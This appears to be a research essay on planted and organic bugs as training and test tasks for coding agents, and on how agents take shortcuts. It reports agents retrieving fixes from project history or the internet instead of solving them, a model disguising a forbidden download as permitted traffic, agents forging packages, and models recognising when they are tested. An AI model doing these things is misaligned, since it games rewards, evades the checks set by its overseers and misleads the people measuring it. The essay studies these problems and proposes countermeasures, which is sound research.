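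The student's weakness in languages other than Python seems to come from its training data, which was all Python, and not from bug injection. On 300 real issues in nine other languages, it resolved 8.4%, compared with 6.5% before training and 43% for its teacher. In the runs that the researchers checked, it sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were plainly in another language.

Sonwane and colleagues ran each BugPilot student model three times on SWE-bench Verified. The student with extra training on deliberate BugInstruct bugs solved 33.0% of the tasks in all three runs, while the one with extra training on accidental FeatAdd bugs solved 39.4%. Both solved about 65% in at least one run, so training on accidental bugs might make an agent more consistent. But for the 14B students, the share of tasks solved in all three runs was lower with FeatAdd training (25.8%) than without it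 (28.4%), so the effect may not be real.

### Where the original code survives

Suppose a pipeline deletes the `- 1` from `page_count` in a public project. An agent with internet access could download the published version, compare the two copies and restore the only line that differs, without reading the bug report. This works less well for an organic bug, because the version with the fix usually contains many other changes.

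The correct code may also survive in the project's version history, in an installed copy of the package, in files left over from earlier runs or in the model's memory. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples from training on deleted features. In one, the model found the type-checking cache described in the section on self-play. In the other, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor discovered both with the help of monitoring agents.

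To prevent shortcuts in Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues restore the test files and replace the project's history with a single new commit. They also forbid the injector to mention the bug in a comment, leave the correct code in a comment or merely comment out a test. *RepoClean* (2026) uses the same single-commit method for a different task, in which agents have to remove obsolete code that the researchers have put back into a project. With the full history, an agent could look up which lines to delete.

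Replacing the commit history doesn't remove published copies of the code or what the model has memorized. It also prevents a normal way of debugging, since developers often search the history for the change that broke something. An agent that does this with an injected bug is debugging sensibly, even though it finds the answer at once. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what its instructions allow.

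### Mined tasks leak answers too

The fix for an organic bug is often public, so an agent may look it up. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article for Cursor, Jain had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file online, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history.

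When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. The auditor's figure implies that roughly 400 successful runs had used a retrieved fix, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without one. Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

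Restricting access isn't always enough. Dan and colleagues describe a Gemini model that disguised a forbidden download as traffic to the permitted address, though the system still refused it. Other agents forged software packages they couldn't download. These runs passed when graded in the agent's own container but failed when the researchers applied the patch to a clean copy.

There is no comparable count for injected bugs, so it isn't known whether agents copy the original code more or less often than they look up a real fix. A comparison would need the same restrictions in both cases, because otherwise a difference in behaviour might only reflect which answer was easier to find.

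### Do agents notice that a task is artificial?

The most direct example is a mined task described by Jain, in which an agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, which was newer than the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, so it looked for the fix. The task looked artificial even though the bug was organic, because the container had a version of jq that already included the fix.

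In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that models in training can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then try tricks to get a better reward. He doesn't say how often this happens or whether injected bugs help models tell the difference.

AI companies' reports on their models contain more systematic evidence, but it concerns tests in general rather than injected bugs. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested. Anthropic also reported that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, though the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found signs that GPT-6 Astra was aware of being tested in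 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort.

Neither figure shows that a model can recognise an injected bug. The WitnessGym experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since two models barely beat chance at telling injected patches from historical ones. But those models saw only patches, while an agent sees a whole repository, perhaps with a one-commit history, no internet access and a bug report that gives the exact wrong value. It could recognise the task as a test even if the bug itself seemed ordinary. Mined tasks often share these clues, so an agent might behave unnaturally on both mined and injected bugs, and a comparison would show no difference.

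### A paired experiment

Some of the material for a direct comparison already exists. SWE-smith re-created 84 Django tasks so that exactly the same tests fail as in the original SWE-bench tasks. Researchers could give an agent both versions with the same bug report, tools and one-commit history. The surrounding code would still differ, because the injected version uses newer Django code. SWE-at-Scale's bugs avoid this problem because they are in the same files as the real ones, but researchers would have to match each pair for difficulty.

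The agents should attempt each bug several times, and researchers should record how many files the agents read before the first edit, whether they reproduce the fault, whether they test the final patch and whether they look for the original code. Afterwards, researchers could separately ask the agents how likely it is that someone planted the bug. Restoring the full history in half the runs would show how much it matters as a clue. Researchers would also need to compare pairs in which the agent solved both bugs, because failed runs are longer.

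The experiment would have to be fairly large. If an agent reproduces about half the bugs, with one run per bug and no correlation within pairs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n) for n pairs. With 84 pairs, that is 7.7 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. With about 360 pairs, the standard error falls to 3.7 points, and the experiment would probably detect a gap of that size.

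### Planted faults in tests of honesty and care

Researchers can also plant bugs to test whether an agent is honest or careful. They might ask it to add a feature next to a planted bug and see whether it reports the bug, or give it a repair it can't complete and see whether it admits this. An agent that recognises the test might be more honest than usual, or might look for a trick, as in Cassano's account. The result could therefore overstate or understate the agent's usual honesty or care.

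Models are more likely to recognise a test when it uses many versions of one scenario. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were variations on three scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that it also recognised the tests without saying so. A test that plants the same few kinds of bug could have the same problem, even if each bug looks realistic by itself.

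Jain found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Looking up the original code isn't dishonest if the test doesn't forbid it, but claiming afterward to have worked out the repair would be. Researchers can check for such false claims by comparing the agent's final message with its recorded actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An agent that never mentions a planted fault may also have missed it, so the test needs to measure separately whether the agent can find that fault when asked to look.

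As a further check, researchers could ask agents to work on code near the 2,457 organic bugs in PROBE's snapshots, which maintainers later fixed, without mentioning the bugs. If an agent reports planted faults much more often than organic ones it is equally able to find, the planted faults are making it look more careful than it is.
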